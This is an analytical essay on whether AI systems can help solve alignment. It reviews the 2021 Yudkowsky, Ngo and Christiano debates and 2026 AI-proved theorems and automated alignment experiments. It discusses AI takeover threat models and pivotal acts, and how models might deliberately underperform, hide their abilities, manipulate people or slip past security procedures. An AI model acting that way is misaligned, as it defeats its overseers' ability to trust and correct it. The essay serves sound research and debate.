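Yudkowsky's most sweeping argument against promising schemes is that they are less likely to work than they seem. If something in a complicated and untested domain seems 40% likely to work, he writes, it has "a 0% chance" in real life. Even a scheme that seemed to him certain to work in theory might have about a 50% chance in practice. He expected alignment to be like rocket prototyping or computer security, but worse, because the target is small, some forces push against the designer, and nobody can fully test the system before facing the real thing.

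This could rule out AI-assisted alignment, which its supporters presented as promising but not certain to work. But the essay never discusses having AI systems do alignment research.

First attempts in rocketry and computer security often fail in ways their designers did not foresee, which is a good reason to apply some discount. But Yudkowsky gives no data on how often schemes that looked 40% likely to work did work, so the size of the discount rests on his judgement. The rocket comparison also fits a single launch better than a research programme, since engineers lose prototypes and then build rockets that fly. Whether alignment researchers can also recover from early failures depends on how much they can learn from weaker systems before the attempt that has to succeed, and Christiano thinks they can learn a lot.

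The implications of Yudkowsky's two examples also depend on how literally one reads them. Suppose "certain to work in theory" means a 99% chance. Cutting that to 50% divides the odds by 99. Dividing the odds of a 40% chance by 99 leaves a chance of about 0.67%, which rounds to 1%, and under the earlier assumptions a plan with that chance would still add about three quarters of a bit. If "certain" means 99.9%, the 40% chance falls to 0.07%, and the plan adds only about a tenth of a bit. Yudkowsky does not say which reading is closer. He adopted log odds because rounding to 0% hides the difference between a bad plan and a much worse one, but his discount rounds that difference away.

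The discount is also a poor reason to single out one plan, because it applies to any untested proposal for aligning powerful AI, including new theory and new kinds of training. If every proposal loses the same number of bits, their ranking doesn't change.

Yudkowsky's remaining complaint was that desperate schemes drew resources away from people who were facing the situation squarely. He thought such schemes usually did active harm as well, because their inventors dismiss counterarguments by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise. The complaint about resources could apply to AI-assisted alignment if it took researchers from better work. But according to MIRI's summary of the September 2021 chat, Yudkowsky had no promising research ideas likely to change the field's lack of progress. On that view, it is hard to say what better research the AI plan was displacing. The plan may do more harm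 by weakening caution, because a company that expects AI to solve alignment has one more reason to build the next system.

### What Christiano accepts, and what the rejection still needs

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts both the log-odds measure and the warning about convenient assumptions. He says people should not decide they might as well assume there is hope, and then act as if they live in one specific, unlikely world where alignment is unrealistically easy. Even if alignment turns out to be easy, they would probably have guessed wrongly about what makes it easy. When things look doomed, he thinks maximising the log odds is a more robust way to benefit from lucky breaks in a messy, hard-to-predict world.

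He remains far more hopeful than Yudkowsky, partly because he thinks alignment could succeed in many separate ways. His own research focuses on cases where almost every factor goes badly, but he thinks much of the chance of survival comes from easier worlds. This fits the dignity rule, because he gives those worlds some probability without assuming he lives in one.

He also wants more than a general willingness to improvise. He writes that if the problem is severe and appears quickly, people would be much better off starting with something that looked workable on paper, even though they would still have to adapt it. By this reasoning, a plan like Leike's has some value even if its first version fails. Yudkowsky's discount, read literally, gives a plan almost no credit for looking workable on paper.

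Christiano and Yudkowsky share the rule but disagree greatly about the odds, so rejecting AI-assisted alignment requires a further claim about that plan. A critic could argue that it has almost no chance even compared with other long shots, because AI weak enough to be safe cannot do the work or because people cannot tell good alignment research from bad. A critic could also argue that attempting it makes survival less likely, for instance because an AI able to do the research would already be dangerous.

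Christiano disputes the factual claims behind these arguments. He expects AI to greatly speed up alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, and he thinks that in almost every field, checking work is much easier than producing it. Someone who accepted both points could still say that the effort should go elsewhere, but would then have to name a plan with better odds.

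## Why weak AI help was judged useless and strong AI help dangerous

In September 2021 Yudkowsky argued that AI weak enough to be safe would not save anybody, and that using AI strong enough to solve alignment would be more dangerous than asking an AGI to do most other things. Together these claims rule out AI-assisted alignment, unless some level of ability is high enough to help and still low enough to be safe. The ability needed depends on what the AI has to accomplish, which Yudkowsky derived from a deadline.

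### The deadline and the act it calls for

Early in his dialogue with Richard Ngo on 5 September, Yudkowsky predicted that, at best, only a very few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years after it was built. Those groups could decide not to scale it to the point where it killed everyone. After that period, too many others would have code that could destroy the world if somebody ran it for more steps on more processors.

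In the September chat, Yudkowsky described to the anonymous guests a scenario in which DeepMind gets AGI first and holds back. Unless China or France steals the code and runs it at once, somebody else gets AGI a year later, and if that is Anthropic, it may hold back too. Within two years the technology starts to reach Facebook's AI laboratory, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal it from one another. He could not see how the world would survive past that point. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that restraint by all the powerful groups would only postpone the deadline, because weaker and weaker groups would become able to build AGI unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped everywhere.

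Somebody therefore has to use the interval to stop everyone else with a pivotal act. Yudkowsky reasoned that this must take an AGI, because if people could carry out such an act unaided, they could do so today, and he knew of no act that would work. His usual example was to build nanosystems (molecular-scale machines) that copy themselves in the open air, and use them only to melt all GPUs, the processors companies use to train and run AI.

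Yudkowsky did not propose destroying the world's GPUs. Machines that hunt down GPUs worldwide have to handle so many details that aligning the AGI behind them would be needlessly hard, and he told Ngo that he had an easier act in mind. He thought both acts were far outside what was politically acceptable. He used the GPU example to show roughly how powerful an act had to be, because he could truthfully tell anyone who was outraged that he wasn't planning it. In *AGI Ruin* he called the example a mild overestimate of the power required.

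The placeholder makes Yudkowsky's argument hard to check. He never named the act he preferred, so nobody else could work out how much alignment it needed, or whether modest AI help would have made it easier.

### Why weak help would not be enough

The guest who suggested confining AI to well-specified problems wanted to limit its actions and have supervisors reject anything weird, even if it seemed to work. Each application would get its own box. The guest did not expect this to scale to superintelligence but hoped it would allow time to study early AGIs. The guest also asked for devastating criticism.

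Yudkowsky replied that people could do plenty with AI too weak to fool them while they waited for a miracle, such as generate pictures of cats, but nothing powerful enough to save the world. He thought an aligned AGI that designed complete nanosystems would be powerful enough, but he did not believe people could vet its designs.

A guest then described a slower route to the same designs. People would work out how to build nanosystems as though AI did not exist, then automate each piece of the work they knew how to check, using the automated pieces to automate more. Yudkowsky answered that DeepMind would do things the easy way, and that China would steal its code and end the world with it "50 years of natural R&D time" before the careful route could produce results. He compared that route to strapping mechanical aids to a horse instead of building a car. He also doubted the training step in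 iterated amplification, because gradient descent copies imperfectly and the fast model would in some places differ from the slow, supervised process it was meant to match.

By his figures, AI would have to speed up the work about 25-fold to fit fifty years of research into a two-year window. But he did not explain how he arrived at fifty years or discuss how much the guest's scheme might speed up the work.

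*AGI Ruin* argues more generally that there are no "pivotal weak acts". The people who want to stop dangerous AGI face other builders who are about as capable and do not want to be stopped. If they cannot win today, they need a system that can work out things they could not, and weakness no longer makes such a system safe. Yudkowsky wrote that people who wanted only safety could build a sponge. His example of a weak act was setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to give scientifically literate arguments about everything, which he thought would be cool but would not stop Facebook's laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

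This argument leaves out quantity. A system no cleverer than an ordinary engineer could still let people do things nobody can do today if they could run a million copies of it cheaply. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano expects early transformative systems to work in roughly this way. Developers would train them on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those abilities in large collaborative projects, with many people involved at first and fewer as automation spreads. He also thinks that before any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AI systems will have either killed people in "more boring ways" or radically advanced human research and development. If the second happens, the builders of the first really dangerous system will be working in a different world from that of 2021, and what counts as a weak act will have changed.

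### Whether anything has to be pivotal

Ngo complained during the dialogue that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default". Yudkowsky offered to discuss this, since he thought many people were optimistic because they believed less dangerous uses of AGI could save the world. They were trying to keep to one line of discussion, so Ngo agreed to work within the idea for the time being. Much of their later argument therefore assumes the premise that Christiano attacks most directly.

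Christiano calls the notion of a single decisive act misguided. In his view, aligned AI can reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, convincingly demonstrating the risk, and using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. For example, if trustworthy systems have already fixed the security flaws in the world's computers and taken the easy profits, a rogue system has less to exploit. None of these measures has to be enough alone. He thinks the search for a decisive act produces unrealistic stories about the future and unrealistic ideas of what AI laboratories should do.

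Suppose, for illustration, that once AGI exists, there is a 50% chance each year that somebody builds a fatal one. Humanity would then have about a 3% chance of lasting five years. Three measures that each halve the yearly risk would reduce it to 6.25% and raise the chance of lasting five years to 72%. The chance of lasting thirty years would still be only about 14%, so people would have to use the extra time to find a more permanent solution. On Yudkowsky's account, the yearly risk would also keep rising as the technology reached weaker groups. Better alignment methods would slow that rise only if those groups adopted them.

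Christiano also objects on political grounds that many of the acts Yudkowsky discusses require one laboratory to gain overwhelming hard power for a fairly limited purpose, such as restricting access to powerful computers. The same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret, how strongly governments would respond to the possibility, and how toxic such a plan is. Preferring this route to ordinary policy work would require extreme confidence about how governments behave, and he doesn't think Yudkowsky knows enough about government to justify it.

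Yudkowsky had already more or less conceded the toxicity of pivotal acts when he said that every known one was politically unacceptable. He held that nothing acceptable would work. But an unacceptable plan is also less likely to succeed, because a government that learns of it can seize the laboratory's computers before the AGI is ready. Yudkowsky compared weak AI help with a pivotal act that succeeds. Partial measures look considerably better when compared with an attempt that governments have every reason to prevent.

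### Asking an AI to solve alignment

Ngo began the 5 September dialogue by agreeing that people would find it very difficult to align arbitrarily capable AIs. He was more hopeful partly because he expected AIs to be doing most of the work at some point. After Yudkowsky explained pivotal acts, Ngo proposed one: "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can".

Yudkowsky replied that this seemed to require extreme levels of alignment and extremely dangerous kinds of thinking. He argued that anyone who could do it safely should first do some other pivotal act that needed less advanced alignment methods. He hoped that if humanity survived, it would be by using a superintelligence only to engineer nanosystems. He considered that lethally dangerous, but less so than using one to solve alignment, which would require it to write AI code and "model human psychology in tremendous detail".

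He told the anonymous guests that people could, in principle, have an AGI that was superintelligent at designing proteins and nanosystems, corrigible enough not to want to improve itself, and worse than a human at psychological manipulation because they had asked it not to think much about that subject. An AI that does alignment research can't have these gaps, which explains this ranking. If it understands how to build minds, it has the knowledge to build a better one, and if it has a detailed model of people, it has much of what it needs to manipulate them.

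Ngo thought the work might be safer than it sounded because it meant solving intellectual problems rather than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky said every AI output affects the world, however the comments in its code describe the task. In his view, the danger arises when a powerful mind thinks about a subject whose solutions bring dangerous strategies within easy reach. He expected the first workable alignment method, if there ever was one, to consist almost entirely of keeping the system from thinking about such subjects.

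Ngo asked about a system that understood the world much better than people do but was much less agentic, meaning roughly that it would have fewer large-scale motivations and less ability to pursue them over long periods. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can build a system that is very good at driving red cars but lacks the basic ability to drive blue ones, because nearly everything it learns about driving applies to both. Developers might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still have the ability. He thought that the skills needed for difficult research and for taking over the world overlapped in a similar way, and that people who could not see what the two had in common would keep overestimating how separable they were.

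Soares, who was moderating, described the overlap with another analogy, which MIRI quotes in its index of the conversations. He compared a plan that reaches a narrow, distant goal to a laser that must be able to refocus and redirect itself to hit a far-off target through fog and mirrors. People who shut the AI down are like the fog, and people who change what it is planning are like the mirrors. Developers want a plan that corrects for every obstacle except these people, which Soares called a very unnatural sort of object to ask for.

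Ngo answered that evolution shaped people in harsh surroundings and in societies that rewarded seeking power, whereas developers can train a network on mathematics or science and give it little reason to seek power. Each person also has to relearn most of what their parents knew, because so little knowledge fits in the genes. Ngo thought this had forced people to become more agentic than they would otherwise have been, and Yudkowsky agreed. Ngo also cited GPT-3, which could already do various reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Yudkowsky called GPT-3 a complicated case, made of huge numbers of memorised shallow patterns, and suspected that making it larger would not be enough to produce a true AGI.

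Ngo also pointed out a bias opposite to the one Yudkowsky had described, which is that people tend to treat different human abilities as a single thing when they don't know how those abilities work. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any mind that could see could also hear. An analogy about cars can't show which of these errors is larger for alignment research. Yudkowsky said that his real reasons came from a theoretical understanding he had repeatedly failed to convey, and that acquiring it might require exercises he had not yet invented. Ngo therefore had to judge the conclusion without seeing much of the argument for it.

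Ngo and Yudkowsky came closer to agreement when Ngo asked how far above human level an AI could get before it decided to take over, if developers had trained it only to answer questions and understand the world. Yudkowsky normally considered the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein very small, but he thought it might matter here. He said people could probably get some useful output from a village-idiot-level AGI without destroying the world, if it had been trained only on subjects like mathematics and Ngo was right about what was happening inside it. He was more worried about an AGI at Einstein's level. Ngo replied that evolution had barely optimised human brains for science, so an AI that matched Einstein at science should be significantly easier to build than one that matched him at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but thought Ngo would still overestimate how far he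 could push an AI's scientific ability without it gaining the other abilities too.

Later Ngo imagined an AI scientist that worked well for hours or days but lost track of its work if it ran for a month, because nobody had trained it to have a long-term memory. Yudkowsky already counted such limits among the obvious ways to reduce danger, though he did not think that all of them together made the problem safe. He noted that one language model trained with a window of about 380 words or word fragments turned out to work with about 4,000. He also kept asking what anyone would do with an AI weakened in this way, saying he could build "a very safe rock" if a rock were enough to save the world.

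That question was a problem for Ngo's proposal, because an alignment method doesn't stop anyone from building an unaligned AGI. Either other groups have to adopt the method, or somebody has to use it to build a system that stops them. Ngo admitted that he was quite uncertain about the geopolitics, but he expected AI to create great wealth and many scientific advances first, so people would take AGI much more seriously by then.

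When they resumed on 14 September, Yudkowsky said Ngo seemed to expect a particular miracle, in which ability would turn out to be less closely tied to pursuing goals than Yudkowsky believed. Ngo asked how likely it was that any miracle would save humanity. Yudkowsky would say only that it was less than 10%, largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of one. MIRI records that on 25 September Ngo argued for expecting narrow AI to become superhuman in many types of scientific research, and that he was hopeful about rewarding agents for doing well on limited tasks.

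### The exception for mathematics

Yudkowsky's theory allowed for one kind of powerful and fairly safe AI. Ngo asked whether it ruled out AIs that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that it ruled out very little, and that if proving theorems could save the world, that would immediately become the obvious line of research.

Yudkowsky then imagined aliens promising to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and c where a + b = c. People could try to build a shallow system that learned an enormous number of patterns in mathematical proofs by setting itself problems and solving them. It might find the proof through memory and search, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. Yudkowsky wasn't sure this would work,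 but his theory didn't rule it out. However, he denied that it had any significant overlap with asking an AI to help solve alignment.

He said that human mathematicians constantly pursue goals because they prove smaller results on the way to larger ones. But developers could put the search for a proof in a separate outer program, like the one in DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero. That program might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself. He thought it plausible that a non-agentic superhuman theorem prover would be much easier to build than other superhuman systems.

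Ngo wanted to extend the exception to science, and Yudkowsky listed ways in which science differs from formal proof. A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. Scientists come up with hypotheses about the real world, so an AI doing science has to model that world. If it also designs experiments, it is planning actions for their consequences. He agreed that an AI really would be less dangerous if it only studied data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run, but he knew of no pivotal act that needed only that ability. He also did not accept that alignment was just a particularly hard scientific problem.

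### What the theorems of 2026 show

AI systems have since proved far more than the one theorem in Yudkowsky's story. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred mathematical results. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) singled out a proof of the unique games conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero. The positions of those zeros determine how precisely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given number.

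Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. It compares two quantities computed from an n-by-n table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The determinant is a sum of products of entries, some with a minus sign, and a circuit that only adds and multiplies can compute it in a number of operations polynomial in n. The permanent is the same sum without the minus signs, and the conjecture is that no circuit of polynomial size can compute it. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent needs at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for large n, where c is some positive constant, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. A polynomial nᵏ equals exp(k log n), so both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial. They are still far below the roughly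 2ⁿ operations that the best known method takes.

The Riemann proof closely fits Yudkowsky's exception in one respect, because nobody has to trust Claude to accept it. Alpöge published 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked the proof over the following day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been mathematically proven unable to accept a false one. The volunteers ran the checkers on an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original could not interfere.

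The systems that produced these results look much less like the shallow prover Yudkowsky had in mind. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge says that he chose the line of attack, which combined two quite different ideas from a simpler setting, and found the right situation to apply it. Claude then far outpaced him near the end and proposed a step that he expected would make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a number theorist's comment in *Quanta Magazine* that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. This sounds closer to the AI Ngo wanted, one that understands mathematics more deeply than people do. The evidence is not conclusive, because hardly anyone understands the proof yet, so it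 reveals little about the thinking behind it.

These systems also had agency in the everyday sense. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve another major problem that autumn. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) describes Claude as hard-working and trustworthy enough to leave unsupervised on a computer for weeks. Ngo's imagined scientist was supposed to be safe partly because it would lose track of what it was doing over such long periods.

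Snider nevertheless considers the proof good news. He argues that superhuman research arrived before AI had broad autonomy in the real world, and that Claude continued to behave well as its abilities grew enormously. It kept working on the problem when it could have claimed the proof was beyond it or steered Alpöge towards something easier. He concludes that there is a period in which AI could automate safety research, because a system that can work through 175,000 files of Lean might also be able to work through the billions of features inside a neural network. A commenter asked how research differed from broad autonomy, apart from not involving robots. Snider also admits that if Claude had tried to break into Harvard's mathematics department to look for someone else's solution, he would have counted on security procedures to stop it. Those procedures date from an earlier incident involving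 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The 2026 results are therefore better described as capability without takeover than as capability without agency. They count against the idea that a system able to do mathematics at Einstein's level will promptly try to seize the world. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, by alexvermeer and Ruby, tentatively credits Marvin Minsky with an old thought experiment in which an AI turns the whole solar system into computing material to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude proved it without doing anything like that. But Yudkowsky had told Ngo that theorem proving would probably be among the slower skills to generalise to taking over the world, so this outcome counts less against his 2021 position than against the thought experiment. His car analogy also held up fairly well, because the proofs came from general-purpose models rather than systems that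 could only do mathematics.

Yudkowsky wrote that people had long named the Riemann hypothesis as the obvious "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. He compared its proof to a private company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%, which is below weapons grade, on a production line that might go further. He expected the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, raises the possibility that he is wrong and that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, in which case an AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

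If Yudkowsky is right about testing, the results are worse news for alignment research than for AI research in general. Developers can measure whether a new model is more capable, and researchers can test some alignment questions too, for example by planting a goal in a model and seeing whether a tool finds it. But nobody can safely test whether a system will stay loyal once it could overpower everyone. Researchers also have no formal sentence meaning "this AI is safe" that, like the statement in Mathlib, experts have vetted and a prover could try to prove. Omohundro's scheme in the 2021 chat, in which hardware would run only programs with a safety proof, lacked both powerful provers and agreement on what they should prove, and only the provers have since become available.

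An alignment method is also hard to use if people don't understand it. Alpöge tried to write the Riemann argument out for human readers, but the result ran to more than 250,000 pages. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero 2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards the unique games conjecture, told Aaronson that OpenAI's paper was impossible to read without AI help. Lean can still certify such a proof, but for an alignment plan of that length, developers would have to rely on people to judge work they cannot follow.

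A commenter on Snider's post questioned whether an automated safety researcher would have anything to find. If alignment is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, the commenter wrote, the proof is excellent news. If lasting alignment is much harder, or does not exist, a system this good may still be a fantastic assistant for building more powerful AI, and the danger would grow faster than the protection. The mathematical results can't show how hard alignment is, because they measure only the AI's ability as a researcher.

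Two companies released proofs of the same famous conjecture on the same day, which fits one part of Yudkowsky's deadline. Companies choose when to publish, so the few hours between the releases may be weak evidence of who was ahead, but it would be hard to argue from them that the leader has a comfortable margin. Forecasters also had little warning. By Yudkowsky's account, they still expected the Riemann proof to come around 2035 when it was only a week away. Neither company could use a proof of VP ≠ VNP to stop the other from building a more dangerous system.

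## Whether useful AI help comes before dangerous AI

AI-assisted alignment could still work if AI became able to help seriously with alignment some time before it could kill everyone. In his first dialogue with Yudkowsky, Ngo expected such an interval because he thought AIs could help before their problem-solving was deep enough for them to decide to take over the world. Yudkowsky expected the interval to be short. In MIRI's transcript, he guessed that the world would have AGI of roughly human ability for less than five years before somebody could destroy the world by scaling up the same systems, though he was less sure of this than of some of his other expectations.

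### The argument that help comes first

Two of the numbered disagreements in Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* concern whether useful AI help comes before dangerous AI. The fourth is about recursive self-improvement, which Christiano expects to look like AI systems doing research and development much as people do and gradually getting better at it. He expects no crucial threshold at which an AI becomes smart enough to improve itself. He reads Yudkowsky as expecting AI to improve itself extremely fast before it can make superhuman contributions to other fields, including alignment, and he considers this mostly unjustified.

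This order determines how much of the problem people must solve alone. If runaway self-improvement comes first, they need a method that already works on a superintelligence. If AI systems can do superhuman research first, people need a method that works on those systems, which can then help with the next generation. Christiano adds that if Yudkowsky does not expect runaway self-improvement to come first, his arguments about the alignment problem that people have to solve appear to be wrong.

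In his seventh disagreement, Christiano says he expects AI systems to be able to generate ideas, notice problems with them and propose changes, all in a small way, well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can do that, he thinks they can also greatly speed up alignment research. He admits that this "doesn't make the problem go away", and asks why AIs would solve alignment if humans don't. He claims only to have answered the argument that self-improvement quickly leads to a lethal situation, and his answer is that AI would speed up alignment research as well as AI research.

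He agreed with Yudkowsky that AI could go from doing a tiny minority of intellectual work to a large majority within a few years. Both therefore expected the critical period to last a few years at most, but they disagreed about what AI could do for alignment during it.

Ngo gave a fuller argument in a document he wrote on 25 September 2021. He and Yudkowsky published it, with comments from several participants, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He started from the history of AI's "grand challenges". People once thought chess required general intelligence, but then a program that was useless for almost anything else won at it. The same happened with Go, StarCraft, Dota and protein folding. Ngo expected the pattern to continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research.

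Yudkowsky's comment on this passage was milder than Ngo expected. He was "pretty fine" with the idea of an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends, but not with the idea of one designing molecular machines that protein-built factories could make. He said these were problems of different orders and thought it was no coincidence that only the second led to a pivotal act. Alignment research could resemble either problem, and he and Ngo had already failed to agree on which.

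Ngo also argued that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is not a reason to expect a sudden leap in AI. Humans can do science and chimpanzees cannot, which seems to suggest that a small change can abruptly turn a limited mind into a general one. Ngo preferred to explain the gap by what each species used its intelligence for, because their brains are very similar and the two lines separated too recently for evolution to have built a new kind of thinking. Chimpanzees had no accumulating culture, so evolution did not reward them for learning technology. Developers train AI on human culture from the start, so on this account AI has no similar leap still to come.

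Carl Shulman pointed out in a comment that abrupt gains can come from sources other than culture. A mind that makes fewer errors at each step can carry out much longer chains of reasoning. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred-step task 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it 90% of the time. Steady improvement in reliability can therefore look like the sudden arrival of a useful or dangerous researcher. Beth Barnes, another participant, doubted the comparison with chimpanzees because predicting the world and influencing it might have much more in common than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science.

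By the end of the document, Ngo thought AI risk was higher than he had previously believed. He had become less optimistic about governments, because the measures that might help seemed to need more competent effort than he thought they would get. Yudkowsky's arguments about goal-seeking had convinced him less than he expected, so he still thought useful AI would come before dangerous AI.

### The argument for a jump

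The most careful defence of Yudkowsky's side came from a theorist who reviewed Christiano's list for LessWrong's retrospective on 2022. The reviewer has a separate research programme and doesn't fully agree with either man. In his fourth disagreement, Christiano assumes that becoming good at self-improvement is like becoming good at anything else. The reviewer's theoretical models suggest instead that powerful self-improvement could arrive early relative to an AI's other abilities and immediately become the main cause of further progress.

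Christiano had earlier modelled AI progress with the equation dx/dt = x², where x is AI's level of ability, so AI improves faster as it becomes more able. The solution is x = 1/(T − t), a hyperbola that rises smoothly and becomes infinite at time T. He had also argued that a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one, so progress stays continuous when the new one overtakes it. The reviewer combined the two ideas in a model where progress follows the higher of two hyperbolas. One represents AI helping with AI research in mundane ways, such as better tools, and the other represents AI designed well for self-improvement.

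An example with invented numbers shows what happens when the curves cross. Suppose ability under the old approach follows 1/(20 − t), with t in years, so that it becomes infinite in year 20. The new approach improves five times as fast at any given level of ability, following 1/(5(12 − t)). It starts at a third of the old one's level and catches up in year 10, when both are at 0.1. The highest level of ability doesn't jump at that moment, but its slope becomes five times as steep. An observer who had fitted the old curve perfectly would expect ability to become infinite ten years later, but it would take only two.

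The model shows that the time left can shrink suddenly even if progress so far has been smooth, but it doesn't establish that a second curve exists. The reviewer thought one did, partly because people seem to have several key abilities that the AI of the time lacked, and expected each to need a real advance. For the same reason, the reviewer expected powerful AI later than either Christiano or Yudkowsky did. A commenter on the review took an intermediate position, expecting gradual progress until AI could do research by itself and then possibly a jump to superintelligence within months, because machines can think so much faster than people.

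The reviewer's objection to the seventh disagreement is simpler and still holds up: a precise goal may be much easier to state for capabilities research than for alignment research, and developers can train an AI only on goals they can score. If so, AI would double the pace of ordinary AI research without speeding up alignment research nearly as much.

The same difference weakens another of Christiano's arguments. He thinks AI systems cannot lie in wait and hide their abilities, because training constantly rewards impressive results and so removes any system that holds back. The reviewer answers that this depends on the training. If developers train an AI on a subject with plentiful data and then use it on a subject with little, it could fail at the second on purpose.

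### When both kinds of research speed up

Christiano says AI would speed up both capabilities research and alignment research. For illustration, suppose dangerous AI is six years of capabilities research away at today's pace, and making it safe requires twelve years of alignment research. The last column shows how much of the alignment work researchers finish before dangerous AI arrives.

| Speed-up of capabilities research | Speed-up of alignment research | Years until dangerous AI | Alignment work finished by then |
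|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6 | 6 of 12 years' worth |
| 4× | None | 1.5 | 1.5 of 12 |
| 4× | 4× | 1.5 | 6 of 12 |
| 2× | 4× | 3 | 12 of 12 |

If AI speeds up alignment and capabilities research equally, alignment stays as far behind as it would have been with no AI help. That is still far better than the second row, in which only capabilities research speeds up, and Christiano's argument depends on this comparison. He told a questioner in another discussion that his position does not require AI to be more useful for alignment than for capabilities. He thinks it is enough for AI to speed up the good developments at the same rate as the dangerous ones.

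This is reasonable for someone who already thought the odds were good. If AI speeds up alignment and capabilities equally, the odds stay the same, so Yudkowsky would be as pessimistic as before. He would become more optimistic only if AI helped alignment more than capabilities, as in the last row.

The table also leaves out everything that AI does not speed up. A law that takes three years to pass would take effect well before the danger in the first row but too late in the third. Christiano has argued that when AI speeds up the world, people should measure time by how much thinking and acting gets done rather than by calendar years. That measure works if trustworthy AI also does much of the thinking about laws and treaties, but less well if legislatures keep their old pace.

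Alignment research may also have parts that AI does little to speed up. Suppose AI makes three quarters of the twelve years' work ten times faster, but the last quarter depends on human judgement and takes as long as before. The whole then takes 3.9 years, roughly a threefold speedup. If AI has only doubled the pace of capabilities research, the dangerous system arrives after three years, about eleven months before the alignment work is finished.

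### Alignment research by AI agents

Anthropic's researchers have given alignment problems to AI agents and compared the results with people's. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a team of nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. One of its authors is Jan Leike, who four years earlier had proposed building an AI to do alignment research.

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, a small-scale version of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The researcher has to find a way of training the strong model so that it does better than its teacher. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Wen and colleagues scored each method by the "performance gap recovered":

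PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on the true answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher gets 60% right and a student trained on the true answers would get 80%, a method that brings the student to 65% has a PGR of 0.25.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Together they ran for 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. One of their simpler methods, which scored 0.68, trained the student first on only the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then more gently on all of them. The best methods searched the strong model's internals for signs of what it had already learned.

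The agents did almost all the work within the task. They proposed ideas, designed small tests, wrote the code, ran the training and shared findings on a forum. They did worse when the developers imposed a fixed sequence of steps. People chose the problem, built the datasets and defined the score. They also gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction to start from. Without those directions, the agents converged on a few ideas, made slower progress and ended with a lower score.

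The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they had far more working hours than the two people and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which made the test partly a practice set. The winning method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another leading method worked on mathematics and failed on programming. When the team tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they had drawn out the model's knowledge badly, though they also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

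A second experiment used problems closer to a developer's daily work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults that already had public tests, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to bypass a model's safeguards. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one fault at a time. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method and trained the faulty model for about half an hour on a single processor. It then tried to improve the safety scores while largely preserving the model's general ability.

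The human baseline was stronger this time. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests. The agents' best methods beat theirs and also reduced the faults on a test the agents had not trained against, in long simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. Starting the agents from the human researchers' ideas did not improve their results. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that such agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers, although people had again chosen which faults to study and how to measure them.

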